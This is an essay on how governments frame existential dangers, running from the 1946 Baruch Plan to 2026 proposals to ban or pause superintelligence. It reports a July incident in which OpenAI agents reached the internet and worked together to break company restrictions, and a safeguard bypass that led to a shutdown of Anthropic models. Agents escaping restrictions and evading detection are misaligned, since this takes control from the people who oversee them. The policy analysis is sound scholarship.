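In November 1945, three months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American, British and Canadian leaders proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946 in its first resolution.

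An American group led by David Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who later argued that law had no bearing on the Cuban missile crisis, worked out what controlling atomic weapons would require. The group, whose advisers included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop a determined government, because the same plants could produce fuel for power stations and material for bombs. It wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. No government would then have had a lawful reason to run such a plant, so finding a government running one would have been a clear warning.

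President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate. Baruch presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Lewis-Jones (2025) uses these words as an epigraph in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*. Baruch's plan added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

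Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the controls. He also refused to give up the veto. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. In December the commission endorsed the main points of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

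Sears's explanation fits much of this. Truman wrote to Baruch that summer that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Each leader seems to have feared the other's bomb more than the existence of atomic weapons.

The dispute over who should disarm first explains the failure almost as well. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Even governments that sincerely feared for the human race could have refused to go first, so a different way of talking about the bomb might not have produced a treaty.

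Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, trace the failure to the system of sovereign states. Anyone who says that humanity may be running out of time also calls that system into question, so policy-makers who work within it tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find the same tendency in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

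### A partial success with biological weapons

Governments did better with biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and in April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that bans developing, producing and stockpiling them.

Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer states a cheap way to kill many people. The measure that followed from framing the weapons as a threat to humanity therefore also served American interests. This supports Lewis-Jones's argument, made about nuclear weapons, that states will protect humanity only if they consider it part of their own national security.

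The Biological Weapons Convention was only a partial success. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The convention is also an unpromising model for AI, because the great powers gave up weapons they thought they could do without, whereas they expect AI to make them richer and stronger.

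### How a dangerous technology becomes hard to give up

Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham builds on Sears in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). When scientists invented the atomic bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. By the time many more people thought it did, governments had organized their alliances and armed forces around it. This is an example of the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do and hard to control afterwards.

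Many people also believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. A president with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4 per cent, but over a century the risk is about 63 per cent. Each generation enjoys most of the benefit and leaves much of the danger to later ones. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) warned that governments might keep attending to more pressing concerns until war broke out.

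Rendall thinks AI might follow the same pattern, though he is less sure. Many researchers see superintelligence as a danger that people have to get through once, by solving alignment. He suggests that alignment may be long and messy and that a solution might not last. In that case, each new model could carry a small risk that seemed worth taking, and a pause would become more expensive as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

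### Applying Sears to the AI race

In 2024 the researcher Gideon Futerman used Sears's thesis to criticize Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". He found that only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger AI poses to everyone. He argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to predict, and that a secret government project would sideline the people most concerned about safety.

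Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead and then use some of it to make AI safe. Futerman doubted this would happen, because a government that regards supremacy as necessary for survival is unlikely to slow down once it is ahead. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the German bomb project had failed.

Some readers accused Futerman of proving his case by definition. Sears's concept of macrosecuritization failure already includes a failure to deal with the danger, so calling such a failure dangerous adds nothing. Futerman admitted he had put the point badly and said the question was whether the national frame causes such failures.

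Other readers thought he had not shown that the humanity frame could prevail for AI. Some expected so much political opposition that national security officials might be the only people able to get anything done. One noted that Aschenbrenner believes researchers could solve alignment within months if they had a sufficient lead. Someone who shares that belief has a reason to race that Sears's historical cases do not address.

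Private investors have put enormous sums into AI since Futerman wrote, which weakens one of his arguments. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Futerman had suggested that human-level AI might cost so much that only a government fearing for its survival would pay for it, which would make a pause fairly easy as long as nobody spread that fear. But companies can evidently sustain a race for commercial reasons, so the race could continue even if nobody presented AI as a matter of national survival.

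### What the humanity frame permits

In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) expected states and global institutions to protect humanity mainly through mutual restraint and resilience. Mutual restraint adds rules for governments to follow. For example, the authority that Acheson and Lilienthal proposed would have limited every government that joined, including their own.

Some supporters of such rules have wanted to force them on states that refuse. In October 1946 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that other countries should press the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war. In March 2023 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and to fear war less than a breach of the halt by a country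 outside the agreement. Article XII of the draft treaty similarly allows pre-emptive action in self-defence.

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a country that has not joined an AI treaty would not violate it by continuing to develop AI. The UN Charter would still forbid an air strike on that country's data centre unless the Security Council authorized one.

The humanity frame could still tempt leaders to strike, because extinction is worse than almost any war. Ministers who feared only for their state had reason to fear a ruinous war just as much, which could hold them back. Suppose, in the earlier formula, that *L* is 100,000, the loss from war is still 1,000, the chance of war is one in five and the legal cost is 5. Even if B's programme has only a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, a strike that removes three-tenths of that danger has an expected gain of 300 and an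 expected loss of 205, so A would strike despite a serious risk of war.

But if A and other countries are building similar systems, destroying B's removes much less of the danger. If a strike removes only a twentieth of it, the gain falls to 50 and A does not attack. Leaders who say they are attacking B to protect humanity while continuing their own programme are therefore hard to believe, and would have trouble meeting Floyd's condition of sincerity.

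Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that anyone can speak for humanity as a whole. They note that people have long disagreed about who counts as human or civilized, and that states have justified wars as protecting human life. Treating everyone as one endangered population also hides that some people create the risks and others are more exposed to them. Wæver based his account of security on the sovereign state, so applying it to the planet may bring in emergency powers and hostility to outsiders. Hobson and Corry fear that powerful states would then pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

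Critics could plausibly object that if the United States and China agreed to ban superintelligence and enforced the ban on everyone else, they would also preserve their own lead. This objection is weaker against a treaty with equal terms that smaller states had helped to write.

States that face the same danger may not respond to it together. *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation* distinguishes security claims that strengthen solidarity between states from claims that push them apart. Using the Covid-19 pandemic and Russian aggression as cases, it finds that divisive claims have become more common. Governments could have treated the virus as a transnational problem but largely did not.

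### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among those who signed.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, took up the demand in Congress by announcing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Bernie Sanders), cited a July incident in which more than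 a thousand AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence broadly, including any system that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks or is capable of disempowering humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would pursue a worldwide ban through agreements, cooperation with allies, and export controls. The bill's summary does not mention force.

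On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he said that it could escape human control and that it threatened "the very future existence of the human race". Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within a few decades. According to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, he also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that he and others earnestly believed AI could kill everyone.

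Sanders's speech is a clear securitizing move. Despite the word "national", its main referent object is humanity. He presents the loss of human control as the point of no return, and a pause and a ban as the way out. But the speech gave nobody any new powers. Under a 1976 statute, only the president can declare a national emergency, and Sanders was asking Congress to pass a law in the usual way.

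He also made a more modest argument, admitting that AI might turn out well without safeguards but saying he would "rather be safe than sorry". He compared AI companies to toy makers and restaurants, which the authorities already regulate. A listener could accept that comparison without believing that AI threatens humanity.

Congress had not accepted the claim by early December. Phillips (2026) reports that earlier legislation by Sanders to create the new federal department had not left committee, and Sanders planned to reintroduce his ban in January. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports that he cited a poll in which 81 per cent of Americans said Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI. The poll is weak evidence that Americans fear extinction, because they may want regulation to protect their jobs or privacy.

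AI companies have made more limited proposals. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to Phillips.

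Amodei thinks a complete halt would be neither practical nor desirable. In an essay earlier in 2026, he complained that some people worried about AI had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". The blogger thezvi replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was misrepresenting those people to make himself look moderate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the more practical objection that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training was due to start or when it does.

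In an August letter published by his office, Bernie Sanders accused Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of betraying their voluntary commitments to pause or stop if they could not make their systems safe. Some executives have said they would go further if others did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to an earlier press release from Sanders's office. Baruch and Gromyko failed to solve the same coordination problem in 1946. In his September essay, Amodei accepted that coordination would eventually have to include authoritarian governments, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

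### Risk instead of threat

Much of what Amodei proposes is risk-based, in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, and does not depend on a claim of mortal danger. In a 2012 article on climate change, Corry distinguished threats from risks by how the harm comes about. A *threat* leads directly to harm, as when an enemy aims a missile at a city. A *risk* is a condition that makes later harm possible, such as poor security at a laboratory.

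If ministers in country A see AI as a threat, they will ask how to stop country B, but if they see it as a risk, they will ask which practices in either country make a disaster more likely. Testing, incident reports and waiting periods address those practices, and ministers can adopt them at home without deciding that B is an enemy.

The language of risk has its own dangers. A threat can end when the enemy gives up, but there are always more conditions that might lead to harm, so precautions can keep spreading. Hobson and Corry point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet.

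### Moving AI out of the language of survival

If ministers had already described AI as a matter of survival, they would need to desecuritize it, that is, return it to ordinary politics. In a 2012 article, the Danish scholar Lene Hansen distinguished four forms of desecuritization.

| Form | What happens | How it might apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilization | The conflict continues, but the rivals stop treating every dispute as a matter of survival | The United States and China discuss AI incidents regularly while still competing |
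| Replacement | A different danger takes the issue's place | Governments stop calling China the danger and start calling uncontrolled AI the danger |
| Rearticulation | A political solution removes the reason for the fear | Inspections show each state what the other is building |
| Silencing | The issue disappears from talk about security, or people in danger cannot get a hearing | A government stops mentioning extinction without doing anything about the risk |

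Stabilization resembles détente. Replacement makes the rival less frightening but keeps the language of survival and the temptation to attack a country that refuses to stop. Silencing can leave a real danger in place. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. This changed the subject but did not show that the safety concerns were mistaken.

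Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not treat AI as a matter of survival. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades because inventors have to turn new methods into products, and organizations then have to change how they work. They also argue that an AI system's power depends on the access and authority people give it as well as its abilities.

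Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can do harm. They favour *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit failures and recover from them, for example through better cyber defences. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted organizations, partly because a failure at one of them would then do more damage. They also consider estimates of the probability of extinction too unreliable to guide policy, which would rule out using Hinton's figure in a formula like the one above.

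The July incident at OpenAI, in which agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They could reply that this was an ordinary security failure, which engineers can repair. Recursive self-improvement is a harder problem, since AI can speed up AI research without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganize. Reuters reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. However, Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is better supported for the use of AI across the economy than for what happens inside the leading laboratories.

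### If ordinary politics is too slow

If the danger is real and AI improves quickly, ordinary politics may not deal with it in time. A laboratory can train several generations of models in the years that a bill may spend in committee. Rendall's history of nuclear weapons suggests that delay also makes the technology harder to give up. People who describe AI as a threat to human survival can reasonably argue that milder language won't get a legislature to act.

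A legislature can, however, decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. A statute could specify what evidence justifies halting a training run, who may order the halt, how long it lasts and which court reviews it. Officials could then act lawfully within hours. Of the four grades of measure, they would be using emergency powers that the law provides, and would have less reason to strain or break the law.

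Late on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the White House improvised, using export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, officials cited a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and said the model could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He argued that Anthropic could not fix it without removing much of the model's ability to write code. If he was right, Anthropic could not realistically meet the condition for ending the order. The government acted quickly, but a company in Anthropic's position could not have known beforehand what would lead to a shutdown or what would end one.

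Amodei's proposed rules would give companies more warning. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that officials could halt the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only under clear procedures. The responsible agency could also extend the waiting period before a company used a much more capable model to improve the next one. The law would also need to limit extensions, because otherwise a temporary halt could become permanent without a vote.

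In 2004, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed limits of this kind for terrorist emergencies. The executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, each extension would need a larger majority, first 60 per cent, then 70, then 80.

A time limit may achieve little unless each renewal requires a larger majority. Under the 1976 American statute, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents renewed the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than forty years. Schmitt would also have objected that lawmakers cannot foresee every emergency. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of dangerous AI abilities, but a law can still specify who decides and when the decision expires.

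Emergency powers of this kind apply mainly to domestic laboratories, so if country A halted its training runs alone, country B could carry on. The two governments could agree that a serious incident in either country would trigger a pause of fixed length in both, with inspectors at the largest data centres. Neither would have to stop first, though each would have to trust that the inspectors had found all of the other's data centres.
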